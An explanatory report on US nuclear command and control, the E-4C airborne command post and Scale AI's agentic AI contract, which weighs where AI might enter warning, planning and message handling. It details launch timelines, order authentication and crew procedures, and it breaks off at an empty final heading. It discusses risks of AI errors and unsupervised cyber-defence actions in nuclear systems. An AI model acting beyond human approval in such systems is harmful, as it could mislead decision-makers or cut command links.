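# AI in nuclear command, control and communications: the E-4C contract and the automation of nuclear decisions

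## How is an order to use nuclear weapons made and sent?

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) means the people, procedures, sensors, networks and command posts that a government uses to warn, direct and restrain its nuclear forces. The American version took shape in the Cold War, when planners wanted the president to be able to answer a Soviet missile attack before the missiles landed. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites estimates that it now consists of 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space, and a forecast that sustaining and modernising them will cost $154 billion from 2025 through 2034. The modernisation includes a replacement airborne command post, the E-4C. In February 2026, the Air Force hired Scale AI to develop artificial intelligence for it.

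*Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's Nuclear Matters Handbook (revised 2020 edition), lists five functions of NC3. Situation monitoring means watching for missile launches and bombers and judging whether they amount to an attack. Planning means preparing strike options. Decision making covers the conference in which the president hears the evidence and decides. Force direction means sending the president's orders to the weapons crews, and force management means running the forces spread across silos, airfields and oceans.

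Two demands apply to all five. The weapons must always work when the president orders their use, even during an attack, and they must never work otherwise. Some measures help meet both demands, but many help meet one and make the other harder to meet. For example, a lock that stops a rogue crew from firing a missile also stops a loyal crew if the unlocking code doesn't arrive.

### Who may give the order

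Only the president can order the use of US nuclear weapons, and he needs nobody's consent. This power is known as sole authority. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a history of launch authority for the Federation of American Scientists, traces it to August 1945, when President Truman took control of further atomic bombing. He had played little part in drawing up the orders for the first bombing. The National Security Council wrote the principle into policy in 1948, and the Pentagon reaffirmed it in 2024.

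The president may ask for advice, but neither Congress nor the military can overrule him, as the Congressional Research Service explains in its brief on launch authority. Officers have a duty to refuse an illegal order, but it is uncertain how much protection that gives. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command (the military command responsible for nuclear forces), told Knight-Boyle that he could not imagine senior officers simply going along with an illegal order, though he conceded it was theoretically possible. The Congressional Research Service expects legal doubts to lead to consultation and an amended order more often than to a refusal.

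In the 1950s President Eisenhower authorised some commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions, a practice known as predelegation. He did so because the United States had almost no early warning and no quick way to send an order from the White House to the forces. Predelegation began in April 1956 with air defence against bombers attacking US territory. By 1959 certain commanders could answer a major attack with nuclear weapons if they had no time or means to reach the president.

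One set of standing orders, codenamed Furtherance, told commanders from 1957 to 1968 to fire a full nuclear response at both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States. In October 1968, President Johnson's advisers urged him to revise the orders, and he did. The last formal predelegation, which covered low-yield weapons for the defence of US and Canadian territory, seems to have ended in 1992, although much of the record is still secret. Kehler told Knight-Boyle in an interview that predelegation ended because officials gradually concluded that its risks outweighed its benefits. Better warning and communications also contributed by giving presidents a realistic chance of deciding in time.

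### From detection to launch

How realistic that chance is depends on how much time is available. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) gives the timetable below for a Russian attack with land-based missiles, which take about 30 minutes to reach the United States. Bruce Blair was a Princeton researcher and a co-founder of Global Zero, a movement to eliminate nuclear weapons.

| Minutes after Russian launch | Step |
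|---|---|
| 1 | Infrared satellites detect the missile's hot exhaust and send the data to warning teams |
| 4 | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence in a nuclear threat |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and call his advisers |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and his options |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in flight; warning teams confirm the attack |
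| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–17.5 | The president states his choice and proves his identity |
| 18–20 | The Pentagon's war room writes and sends the launch order |
| 20–22 | Crews check the order, target and unlock the missiles, and send launch signals |
| 22–27 | US land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to detonate |
| 35–40 | US submarines begin to fire |

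Satellites detect the heat of a missile's exhaust during the four to seven minutes that its rocket engine burns. They pass the data to Strategic Command in Nebraska, to the Pentagon, and to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which the United States runs jointly with Canada. Radars in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts provide a second check. The rule that two kinds of sensor working on different physical principles should confirm an attack is called dual phenomenology. It reduces the risk of false alarms, which have a long history, because a fault or unusual natural event that fools an infrared camera is unlikely to fool a radar at the same moment.

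This step also involves human operators, who watch automated displays and telephone the sensor sites to confirm what they see. According to the Department of Defense, the final assessment combines the sensor data with the NORAD commander's judgement of whether the data are valid. Greg Weaver, who worked on nuclear policy for the Joint Staff, told Knight-Boyle that confidence in a warning can be very high but certainty is almost unattainable.

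The timetable leaves little time to apply the two-sensor rule. By minute 10 the president has been briefed, based on satellite data and any available intelligence, but the radars detect the missiles only between minutes 10 and 15. If radar confirmation comes at minute 15, he has two minutes left to consider it. He does not have to wait for it, and Knight-Boyle notes that a president might decide before data arrives from the ground systems.

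The discussion begins as an emergency conference, in which officials try to establish what is happening. It becomes a formal nuclear decision conference once the president wants to discuss strike options. The senior duty officer at the National Military Command Center, the Pentagon's war room, manages it. The Secretary of Defense, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other senior figures should join the call but may not. Blair writes in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* that in exercises and real incidents in the decade or so before 2018, notification often failed to reach them in time, and that on some occasions the president would have had only the head of Strategic Command to talk to.

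Planners write war plans in advance because there would not be enough time to write one when it was needed. They start from the president's guidance, select targets, match weapons to them and send the results through legal review. They then keep the plans current, for example by removing a silo from the target list if Russia dismantles it. A military aide accompanies the president with the options in a satchel called the "football". One former aide to President Clinton compared the simplified list of options to a "Denny's breakfast menu". The president can also decline to choose and wait, or ask for an option that is not on the list. The staff at Strategic Command could put together a new strike with a few weapons fairly quickly, but not one with hundreds.

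To give an order, the president must first prove his identity with a code printed on a card called the "biscuit". This code identifies him but doesn't unlock any weapons, so the popular term "nuclear codes" is misleading. The war room then turns his choice into an emergency action message, a coded order of about 150 characters. It contains the number of the chosen plan, the launch time, the codes that unlock the weapons, and other codes that let the crews check that the message is genuine.

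The crews compare those last codes with a sealed card from their own safe. A match shows that the message came from a command centre that holds the codes, but not that the president gave the order. Blair points out that the war room and its alternates hold every code in the message, so the crews have to trust that he did. They are also not told why he gave the order, so they have no basis for judging whether it is lawful. Anyone who wants to question the order has to do so before the message is sent.

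The final step in launching land-based missiles is a vote. Each squadron of 50 missiles has five crews of two officers, and a crew votes to launch when both officers turn their keys together. A launch needs two votes, so two crews can launch the missiles even if the other three refuse or are dead. A submarine launch takes four people, including the captain, and about 15 minutes. Nobody can recall or disarm the missiles after launch.

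### How much time the president has

Blair's timetable leaves the president seven minutes to deliberate, and the Congressional Research Service reports estimates of under ten. In his 2018 article, Blair wrote that in some high-threat situations the briefing might last 30 seconds, after which the president would have six minutes or less. Lewis, a nonproliferation specialist at the Middlebury Institute, gives a maximum of 18 to 28 minutes. He subtracts only the launch procedures (two minutes for land-based missiles and twelve for submarines) from the flight time. His figure is compatible with the shorter ones because it also includes the time used by the warning teams and commanders.

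A missile from a submarine close to the US coast could arrive in about 15 minutes. Blair doesn't break that total into steps, but his other figures allow a rough estimate. According to his 2018 article, as many as 400 land-based missiles could be launched within five minutes of the president's order. To launch them before a 15-minute missile landed, the president would have to give the order by minute 10, just as his briefing ends in the table above. The slower 2019 timetable allows five minutes between the decision and the first launch and another five to launch the rest, so the president would have to decide by minute 5, when officers might still be trying to reach him. Unless the warning teams and briefers worked much faster than the table shows, the warheads would land before all the missiles were launched.

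The race matters mainly for missiles in silos, which may be lost if they are not fired before the enemy's warheads arrive. Submarines at sea are very hard to find, and the table shows them opening fire after the Russian warheads have begun to land. Bombers can take off and wait. NTI's *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* (2016) defines launch under attack as the option to fire the silo missiles after the enemy's missiles have left the ground and before they arrive. Some writers call this launch on warning.

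Under official policy, the United States does not rely on launch under attack, which means firing before incoming missiles land. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress required of the Pentagon, argues that the pressure to fire would be high only if an adversary launched a massive strike that looked likely to destroy most US nuclear forces, which it considers extremely unlikely. The study also objects to timetables that run straight from warning to launch. It argues that officials go back and forth between assessing the situation and working out what to do, and that an order to fire is only one possible result and not the default.

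Blair thought practice had drifted from policy. Blair (2007) described the decision process as largely "quasi-automatic", with the country going to war by checklist. He later quoted General Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces, who described a system "structured to drive the president invariably toward a decision to launch under attack". Blair maintained that exercises in 2018 still rehearsed the decision that way.

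Outsiders cannot settle this disagreement. Blair was campaigning to abolish prompt launch, and his evidence came partly from exercises that are not public. Chambers and colleagues recommend keeping prompt launch, and they were writing for the department that runs the system. But the two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because one concerns what a president is free to do and the other what the staff around him have practised. The timetable is best read as the shortest schedule the system must be able to meet. A president willing to absorb a first strike before responding has far longer.

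### What the aircraft add

Riding out an attack only makes sense if someone with the authority to respond survives it and can still reach the forces. Chambers and colleagues consider an attack aimed at the national leadership the most worrying case for decision time. A president who doubts that he or the command system will survive has a reason to give the order early. Predelegation was one answer to that problem. An airborne command post is another, and it leaves the decision with the president or a lawful successor.

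The Air Force has four E-4Bs, which are modified Boeing 747-200s. Each can serve as the National Airborne Operations Center, a command post for the president and the Secretary of Defense if an enemy destroys the centres on the ground. One is always ready to take off within minutes, and the Air Force varies its base at random so that an attacker cannot know where to aim. The aircraft can replace the Pentagon's war room, since leaders aboard can take part in the conference and the staff can send the emergency action message.

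Blair notes that if the war room stopped communicating, an alternate centre near Camp David, the president's retreat in Maryland, would formally take over, followed by the E-4B. He expected Strategic Command's headquarters to take over in practice, because it is always on high alert and has better equipment. The E-4B becomes indispensable once all of these fixed sites are lost.

The Navy's E-6B, a modified Boeing 707, backs up Strategic Command's operations centre. It also relays the president's orders to submarines, missile control centres and bombers, and serves as an airborne launch control post, from which its crew can launch Minuteman III missiles from their silos if the underground crews no longer can. Roughly, the E-4B is where national leaders would decide, and the E-6B is there to ensure that their orders arrive and are carried out. A new Navy aircraft, the E-130J, will soon take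 over only the relay job, and the Air Force has begun work on a successor for the launch control mission, according to the Congressional Research Service.

### Four kinds of software

Computers already do much of this work. They carry satellite data to the warning teams, predict where missiles will land and drive the displays that operators watch. In *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Dumbacher writes that most of the current modernisation replaces analogue equipment with digital and need not involve artificial intelligence. She names planning systems, intelligence data and early warning as the likely exceptions. "Automation" and "AI" can refer to very different things, so it helps to separate four of them.

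Fixed-rule automation follows instructions that a programmer wrote in advance, such as sounding an alarm whenever a reading passes a set level, and an engineer can trace any result back to the rule that produced it. In machine learning, a computer adjusts a statistical model until it fits many examples. The model can then sort or predict new cases using patterns that nobody wrote down. A language model is a machine-learning system trained on enormous quantities of text to predict what comes next. This training lets it answer questions, summarise reports and draft plans in ordinary language. Agentic AI, which Scale AI is to develop for the E-4C, is software that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal with little prompting, usually with a language model at its core. For instance, it might search a database, run another program on what it finds and choose its next action from the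 result.

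## What has the Pentagon bought for the E-4C?

The Air Force is buying the E-4C and its AI agents under separate contracts. In April 2024 it hired Sierra Nevada Corporation, an American aerospace and defence company, to turn used airliners into airborne command posts for about $13 billion. In February 2026 it hired Scale AI, a San Francisco software company, to develop the agents, and that contract has since grown to about $44 million. The Air Force has released far more information about the aircraft than about the agents.

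### The aircraft

The Air Force announced Sierra Nevada's award on 26 April 2024, valuing it at about $13.08 billion and expecting the work to end in July 2036. Besides aircraft, the money pays for training equipment for the mission crews and maintainers, and for laboratories where engineers check that the systems work together, according to Rosenberg in *US Air Force awards Sierra Nevada Corporation contract to build Survivable Airborne Operations Center*. Rosenberg also writes that the E-4C will take over the E-4B's routine job as the defence secretary's main transport.

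The $13 billion is an estimate, not a fixed price. HigherGov's *FA283424CB002*, an entry in a commercial database of federal contracts, lists the pricing as "cost plus incentive fee". The government repays the company's allowable costs and adds a fee that shrinks if the final cost is above an agreed target and grows if it is below. The Air Force therefore pays at least part of any overrun. HigherGov puts the contract's potential value at about $12.2 billion, almost $0.9 billion below the announced figure, perhaps because the two totals count different options. The end date has also moved earlier, from July 2036 to April 2036, but ten weeks in a twelve-year contract is weak evidence of faster progress.

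Boeing no longer builds the 747, so Sierra Nevada had to buy existing aircraft. It got five 747-8s from Korean Air, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian report *США додали $12 млн на ШІ для нового «літака Судного дня»* (2026). The company is fitting them with new communications, computers and mission equipment, and shielding them against radiation and electromagnetic pulse, the burst of energy from a nuclear explosion that can wreck distant electronics. The first test flight was on 7 August 2025, and flight and ground tests have continued in 2026.

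That flight came early in the programme, whose main design phase runs to the end of 2031, according to Gazeta.Ru's *ВВС США запросили средства на создание нового «самолета Судного дня»* (2026). The Russian news site cites an analysis of US budget papers by RIA Novosti, the Russian state news agency. The Air Force has asked Congress for $2.2 billion for the E-4C in fiscal 2027, 23.2% more than the year before, which implies about $1.8 billion in fiscal 2026. The increase would pay for more engineering and testing. The Pentagon also plans to spend about $3 billion on air base infrastructure and more than $5.4 billion on finished aircraft, with purchases starting in 2029. These figures are second-hand, so they are best treated as approximate.

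If the dates are right, the Air Force will start paying for finished aircraft about two years before the main design phase ends. Such overlaps save time, but if a late test exposes a fault, the service has to refit aircraft it has already bought. Deliveries should finish by 2036.

The Air Force is paying to keep the E-4Bs flying until then. Defense Daily reports that the Air Force raised the ceiling on Boeing's support contract for the old fleet from $1.5 billion to $4.2 billion. The work includes engines, heavy maintenance and "obsolescence studies", which look for ways to replace parts that nobody makes any more. Another contractor, Strategic Mission Systems, will support the E-4B's communications until June 2037, according to GovCon Wire. That contract would let the Air Force keep some of the old aircraft in service for a year or so after the last E-4C is due, though it doesn't show that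 the Air Force plans to.

### The software

The second contract, FA875126C0001, is titled "Agentic Artificial Intelligence for the E-4C/Survivable Airborne Operations Center". Geekweek, a Polish technology site, gives its original value as $32,247,194. By early October 2026 the Air Force had added $12.1 million, raising the total by more than a third in about eight months, to $44.3 million. InternetUA reports that the work should last until 5 November 2027.

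InternetUA also reports that the Air Force committed $5 million at the start, from its research and development budget for fiscal 2026. The $32.2 million is the value of the work in the contract, while the $5 million is the money the Air Force had set aside to pay for it. American agencies often fund long contracts in instalments. The increase in October raised the contract's total value, but the Air Force has not explained what the extra work is or whether the original work became more expensive.

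The first six characters of a federal contract number identify the purchasing office. FA8751 belongs to the Air Force Research Laboratory, according to BidsFactory's *SCALE AI, INC*, which draws on the government's procurement database, SAM.gov. The office buys for the laboratory's Information Directorate in Rome, New York, which works on computing, networks and command systems. Sierra Nevada's contract number begins with FA2834, so a different office bought the aircraft.

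The February details are better supported than the October increase and the end date. BidsFactory copies its entry from an official record, and it matches Geekweek on the company, the month and the February value to the dollar. InternetUA takes the October increase and the end date from a single report by the trade site Defence Blog. BidsFactory's entry still shows the original $32.2 million, but nothing contradicts the later figures.

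The Air Force has not disclosed what the agents will do, or whether they will run on the aircraft or on ground computers. Without knowing the tasks, nobody outside the programme can work out which data the agents would read, which other systems they could operate or which of their steps a person would have to approve.

The location matters because the E-4C is meant to operate after an attack has destroyed the ground command posts. Agents on board would have to work within the aircraft's limits on power, cooling and computing, and keep working after it had lost contact with the ground. Agents in a data centre could use much larger models, but such an attack might well destroy the data centre or cut the link to it, so they would be useful mainly beforehand, for work such as planning, training or maintenance. The two could also be combined, with software preparing material on the ground and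 a smaller version running on the aircraft.

Congress has shown interest in airborne command posts, but not in a way that fills these gaps. Section 154 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which the president signed on 18 December 2025, holds back part of the Air Force's operating money until the service submits a report setting out a strategy for keeping an "Airborne Command Post". According to Geekweek, which presents the section as background to the E-4C, the Secretary of the Air Force must prepare the report with the head of Strategic Command. The report must consider building more C-130J-30 transport aircraft for that purpose and explain how the command post would fit with a programme called Secondary Launch Platform-Airborne.

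Those details suggest that Section 154 concerns the E-6B's successors far more than the E-4C. The Navy is building the E-130J on the C-130J-30, and "secondary launch platform" describes the E-6B's launch control job. According to Geekweek, the section covers aircraft and production and has no requirement about AI.

### What the contract implies

The title links the agents to the E-4C, but not necessarily to work aboard the aircraft. BidsFactory words it slightly differently, as agentic AI "for Survivable Airborne Operations Center (SAOC) Program". A programme includes the offices, laboratories and contractors that produce the aircraft as well as the aircraft. Agents for the programme might search engineering documents, draft test plans or track spare parts, and never handle a military message. Geekweek and InternetUA suggest more ambitious uses, such as sorting messages and preparing options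 for the staff, but both present these as possibilities that the Air Force has not confirmed.

The purchase seems more likely to be for the command post than for office paperwork. An office that only wanted help with paperwork could probably buy an existing product, and would have less reason to go through a research laboratory whose specialities include command systems. This is an inference from what would make sense, and the Air Force has published nothing that settles the question.

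Scale AI's agents are paid for with research and development funds, which cover designing and testing something new. The E-4B support contracts draw on operations and maintenance funds, which keep existing equipment running. The agents are therefore in development, at least in the Air Force's accounts. The E-4C is also in development, and the Air Force intends to use it, so the funding does not show that the agents are only an experiment.

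The $44.3 million is about a third of one per cent of the aircraft contract, or roughly $2 million a month over the 21 months or so from February 2026 to November 2027. Assuming an engineer costs the company $350,000 a year, that would pay for about 70 of them, with nothing left over for computing. A team that size could build a serious prototype but would struggle to rebuild the command post's software from scratch, so the agents will probably work with systems that other companies supply. Even so, a small program that determined which reports reached the president first could matter more than a large one that scheduled maintenance.

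Scale AI's work ends in November 2027, before the Air Force plans to start buying finished aircraft and about four years before the main design phase ends. The strongest inference from these dates is that nobody will use these agents on an operational E-4C during the present contract, unless the aircraft programme speeds up a great deal. Sierra Nevada's engineers would have time to build the results into the design, and might do so. The Air Force might also extend the contract again, or let it lapse.

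None of this shows that AI will have a part in a decision to launch nuclear weapons. The E-4C is a command post for all US forces, and much of the work aboard would be the same in a conventional war or a natural disaster. The title could describe agents that summarise weather reports or agents that compare strike options. The contract cannot change the president's sole authority to order a nuclear launch. If the agents affected a launch decision, they would do so through the information and options that reached the people making it.

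### What Scale AI sells to the military

The company's other defence work gives some idea of what it can supply. Scale AI made its name in data labelling, in which people tag images or text so that a machine-learning system can learn from the examples. It now also sells software for building models and agents. Scale AI describes its Data Engine as a platform for building, testing and deploying computer vision models, which recognise objects in images. *Scale AI Expands Pentagon AI Partnership To $500 Million* (Chowdhry, 2026) describes another product, Donovan, as a platform for decision support with generative AI, which refers to models that produce text, images or other material, including language models.

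The published project most similar to the E-4C contract is Thunderforge, which aims to bring AI into military planning. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys from commercial technology companies, gave Scale AI a prototype contract for it in March 2025. According to The Washington Times (2025), the system combines Scale AI's agents with software from the defence company Anduril and language models from Microsoft. The agents simulate war games and planning scenarios. According to InternetUA, the system is meant to process large amounts of information, generate possible courses of action, and then run computer war games to estimate how each might turn out.

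Thunderforge is for planning at the "operational and strategic" levels. "Strategic" here means the highest level of military planning, although in discussions of nuclear weapons it often refers to long-range nuclear forces. The project is evidence that Scale AI sells agents that help staffs compare plans. Nobody has reported that Thunderforge covers nuclear plans or that the E-4C will use any of its software.

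The company's largest Pentagon deal is broader still, and is meant to bring computer vision and generative AI decision support into military planning and operations. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office signed the agreement with Scale AI in September 2025, for up to $100 million. Eight months later the office raised the limit to $500 million, according to Washington Technology's *DOD grows Scale AI agreement to $500M* (2026). Dan Tadross, who runs the company's public sector business, said in Bloomberg Government's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026) that the Pentagon had been "pushing the limits" of the first agreement.

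The $500 million is a ceiling, and the Pentagon may spend less. Any part of the department can order under the agreement at prices already negotiated, and Scale AI advertises that a new project needs no new competition. The company's software is available on the Pentagon's unclassified, secret and top-secret networks, according to Intelligence Community News' *Scale AI announces expanded CDAO agreement*. This does not mean the software is connected to the systems that carry nuclear orders.

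The E-4C work appears to be outside this $500 million agreement. The research laboratory gave the work its own number, and the letter C in that number marks an ordinary contract. The $500 million agreement is an "other transaction", which avoids many of the usual federal purchasing rules. Scale AI's list of the agreement's customers includes parts of the Army, Navy and Marine Corps, defence agencies and the defence secretary's offices, but not the Air Force.

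| Scale AI's work | Buyer | Start | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thunderforge prototype | Defense Innovation Unit | March 2025 | Undisclosed; reportedly several million dollars | Quartz |
| Department-wide agreement | Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office | September 2025 | Up to $500 million | Washington Technology |
| Agents for the E-4C | Air Force Research Laboratory | February 2026 | $44.3 million | InternetUA |

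In August 2025 Scale AI won a $99.5 million Army contract for research and development that runs to August 2030 (Jamison, 2025). That averages about $20 million a year, compared with about $25 million a year for the E-4C contract. The E-4C contract is substantial for Scale AI but hardly exceptional.

Scale AI is also trying to move its agents from offices into military equipment. In March 2026, a month after the E-4C award, it signed an agreement with BAE Systems, a British manufacturer of weapons and military electronics. Cushman reports in *BAE Systems partners with Scale AI for agentic AI defence offering* that the two companies want to speed up the use of AI in "operational platforms", such as aircraft, ships and vehicles. Scale AI's interest in this kind of business makes it slightly more plausible that the E-4C's agents will be used on board, but it doesn't indicate what they would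 do there.

In 2024 Scale AI also began helping the Pentagon test AI systems. Alexandr Wang, then its chief executive, said his team was building benchmarks that the department could use to scrutinise language models. Experience of testing is useful to a company that builds agents, but it would be a poor arrangement if the Air Force relied on Scale AI's own tests to decide whether the company's agents were fit for a command post.

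Scale AI says its military systems work under human supervision, according to InternetUA. This is the company's own description of its products in general, and the Air Force has not published any term of the E-4C contract that defines such supervision. "Human supervision" could mean that an officer approves every step an agent takes, or that the officer sees only the finished summary.

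## Which tasks in nuclear command could AI software do?

The Air Force has not said what Scale AI's agents will do, but senior officers have said publicly which jobs they would like AI to do in nuclear command. Most of these involve handling data faster. The officers have also ruled out letting AI order a launch. Many tasks fall between handling data and ordering a launch, and officials have described them only loosely.

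### What the commanders have asked for

General Anthony Cotton led Strategic Command from December 2022 to December 2025. His fullest public account of AI is in *Sea, Land, Air, and NC3* (2024), the transcript of an event at CSIS, a Washington think tank. He wanted AI to help with planning, intelligence and surveillance material, and keeping track of his own forces. His staff could not process all the data they received, and he said that without AI, terabytes of it would "hit the floor". If a president asked him for something new, he wanted to be able to return with options in a couple of minutes instead of a couple of hours.

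Cotton said Strategic Command would never have a "WOPR", the computer that nearly starts a nuclear war in the 1983 film *WarGames*. In August 2024 he told reporters that the rules for US strategic forces prohibit using AI to authorise nuclear operations, according to The Washington Times (2024). In *Statement of General Anthony J. Cotton*, given to the Senate the following March, Cotton (2025) promised more broadly that the United States will keep a human in the loop "for all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise from the order itself to the information behind it. Cotton did not list the actions he considered critical, so it is unclear whether the promise covers summarising intelligence reports.

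In *2024 Department of Defense Intelligence Information System worldwide conference keynote address*, Cotton (2024) also called for research into unexpected behaviour by AI models, errors that cascade from one model to another, and AI that enters nuclear decisions indirectly. He said in the same speech that Strategic Command was already developing "human-led decision support tools" that use AI, so development had begun before the research he wanted was complete.

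Admiral Richard Correll succeeded Cotton in December 2025. In March 2026 he told a House subcommittee that AI was among the technologies changing the character of war, according to The Washington Times (2026). In Breaking Defense's *‘No such thing as a regional conflict anymore,’ STRATCOM chief says* (2026), he argues that controlling information may come to matter as much as controlling territory. He also wants the military to protect the integrity of the information behind its decisions and to coordinate autonomous systems with human control, according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*. In these remarks he is warning that enemies will attack the information commanders rely on, more than he is listing technology to buy.

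The Air Force wants to move faster. In the AI strategy it cleared for publication in April 2026, the Department of the Air Force (2026) sets out to become an "AI-first force", with decision-support tools, maintenance forecasts, custom agents and AI that runs aboard aircraft. It wants testers to gather enough evidence to support a quick decision to field a system, without "an exhaustive checklist that delays deployment". It also says a system's trustworthiness should match the risk of its mission, which implies stricter tests for nuclear command. But the strategy doesn't discuss nuclear command, so it doesn't specify how strict those tests would be for the E-4C.

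Some of these uses are much closer to deployment than others. A use is fielded if forces rely on it now, in development if an organisation has said it is building the software, and proposed if an official or specialist has publicly suggested it. It is conjectured if it looks technically possible but no commander has asked for it.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), retired Air Force lieutenant general Jack Shanahan found no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures. His statement was probably too strong even then, because six months earlier Cotton had told the Senate that he saw opportunities to adopt AI in "the nuclear systems architecture". It would be easier to defend if limited to warning, decisions and launch orders.

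### Situation monitoring

Software already converts satellite and radar readings into missile tracks and predicted points of impact. One proposed use of machine learning is to improve sensor fusion, which combines readings from several sensors into one picture. A model might match a faint satellite detection to a later radar track, identify the missile type from how its engine burns, and estimate how likely the whole pattern is to be an attack. Shanahan reports that many specialists who worry about AI in nuclear command also see better early warning as a possible benefit.

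Such a model would need live data from the sensors and a large number of past examples. Engineers have records of missile tests and space launches, but none of a large nuclear attack, so they would have to train the model partly on simulations, which contain assumptions about what an attack would look like. The work would also involve several military commands. Correll's written answers in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN* explain that Space Command manages the global sensors, NORAD handles aerospace warning and Strategic Command is responsible for missile threat assessment.

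If the model reported an attack that wasn't happening, officers might call the president within minutes. If it classified a real attack as noise, he would lose some of the little time he has to deliberate. Fusion could also weaken the two-sensor rule, because a single program that processes both satellite and radar data could make the same mistake with each. Using a separate model for each kind of sensor, and having people compare the results, would preserve more of the rule's protection.

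Language models are better suited to summarising intelligence. A model could read thousands of reports, translate them, remove duplicates and produce a short brief. Cotton proposed using AI on intelligence and surveillance material, and the wider US government is already testing such tools. In September 2025, Shanahan considered language models too brittle, skewed and opaque for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions. Models have improved since, but it is still hard to trace why a model included one fact and left out another.

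Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning, because a nuclear planner may rely on a report about conventional forces without knowing that a language model wrote part of it. The analyst who used the model may not know that the report will be used for nuclear planning. Other analysts might have weeks to find a mistake in peacetime, but in a crisis the report could reach the president's advisers within an hour.

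AI might also forecast a launch before it happens. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* argues, from contracting records and officers' statements, that AI is entering systems for "left of launch" operations, which aim to stop enemy missiles before they leave the ground through cyberattacks, sabotage or air strikes. The article is openly critical of the idea, and its evidence does not show that nuclear commanders already depend on such forecasts. A wrong forecast would pose a different danger from a false radar warning, because radar could not disprove it with no missile in the air, and an American strike on the launchers might provoke the attack it was meant to prevent.

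### Planning

Planners already use computers to match weapons to targets and time their arrival, so that one warhead does not destroy another. This is largely a mathematical problem, and a language model is a poor tool for it. A language model would be more useful for turning a request in ordinary language into instructions for the planning software, and then describing the resulting plan in terms that a president could follow.

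Cotton proposed AI for planning, and his command said it was developing decision-support tools. He did not say whether those tools draft nuclear options. Tools that did would need current lists of targets and available weapons, the president's guidance, legal limits, and estimates of enemy defences and civilian deaths. An out-of-date entry in any of these could ruin an otherwise sound plan.

Translating a request from ordinary language into a strike plan is a likely source of errors. Suppose the president asks for a strike that leaves the enemy's leaders able to negotiate. An AI agent might remove their bunkers from the target list but keep the communications site they would need to make a call. Each line of the plan would look correct, and only someone who remembered the purpose of the request would notice the problem.

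Review also limits how much time AI can save. Suppose staff need 90 minutes to draft a new option and 30 minutes for military and legal review. If an agent cut the drafting to two minutes, the whole process would still take 32 minutes. To reach Cotton's couple of minutes, the staff would have to skip most of the review or do it in advance, perhaps by letting the agent combine only parts that lawyers and planners had already approved. Reviewing in advance is safer, but it gives the president fewer new choices.

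### Decision making

Current software carries the voice and video calls of the president's conference, and Cotton told the Senate that upgrades to the conferencing network were under way. A language model could also transcribe the call, look up facts and set the options side by side. These uses are conjecture and would require access to the conference itself. An error in the transcript could also mislead someone just joining the call, for example by changing an adviser's "possible" to "probable".

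A more ambitious use would be to forecast how an adversary would respond to each option. Thunderforge, Scale AI's planning project, already uses computer war games to estimate how military plans might turn out. A nuclear version would need information about the adversary's forces, doctrine and leaders. There would be almost no evidence to test its forecasts against, because no two countries have fought a nuclear war with each other. A model could still produce a precise figure, such as a 70% chance that the adversary would stop fighting after a limited strike, but the president would have no way to check it before ordering the strike. Cotton's public lists of what he wanted do not include such forecasts, so this use is also conjecture.

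### Force direction

Cotton says nuclear officers need to know whether an order is authentic, when to fire, and whether a later message has told them to stop. A launch order is short and has a fixed format, so conventional software can check and send it, and engineers can test that software completely. A language model might produce different text from the same input. This variation is useful for drafting a memo, but an unlock code must be copied exactly. AI would add little to the transmission of orders, and none of the commanders has asked to use it for that. An error could stop a lawful order from arriving or, in the worst case, help a false one pass as genuine.

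The case for AI is stronger in handling the other messages around the order. In a crisis, a command post would receive requests, acknowledgements, damage reports and corrections through several networks at once. A model could sort them by subject and urgency, but it would need access to all the queues and a reliable way to recognise a message that cancels an earlier one. If it ranked a recall order for bombers below routine weather reports, the bombers would keep flying towards their targets until someone found the order. This use is conjecture, although the E-4C contract may cover it.

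Using AI to reroute messages is also conjecture. Ordinary networks already follow fixed rules to send traffic around failed links. Machine learning might do better after a nuclear attack, for example by predicting which radio frequencies would still work after explosions had disturbed the upper atmosphere. The model would need reports on the state of each link, but the attack could stop those from arriving. A wrong prediction would delay messages or crowd them onto a link that was about to fail. A launch order is short enough for staff to broadcast over every surviving link at once, so better routing matters more for larger transmissions such as video calls and intelligence files.

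Official plans for AI in NC3 are most explicit about cyber defence. Congress directed Strategic Command to run a Cyber Instrumentation Pilot, which is developing a standard way to monitor NC3 sites and aircraft for intruders. Cotton told the Senate that he wanted AI and machine learning to improve awareness of cyber threats and speed up the response. A learned model could compare each network's traffic with its normal pattern.

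Nuclear networks may behave very differently in a crisis, so a model trained on routine activity could mistake an emergency for an intrusion. If the software only raised an alarm, an operator could check before acting. Software that could disconnect equipment without approval might cut a working link between the president and his forces, but an operator who has to approve every disconnection may be too slow to stop a fast attack. One compromise would be to let the software isolate office computers automatically but require a person's approval to disconnect anything that carries warnings or orders.

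### Force management

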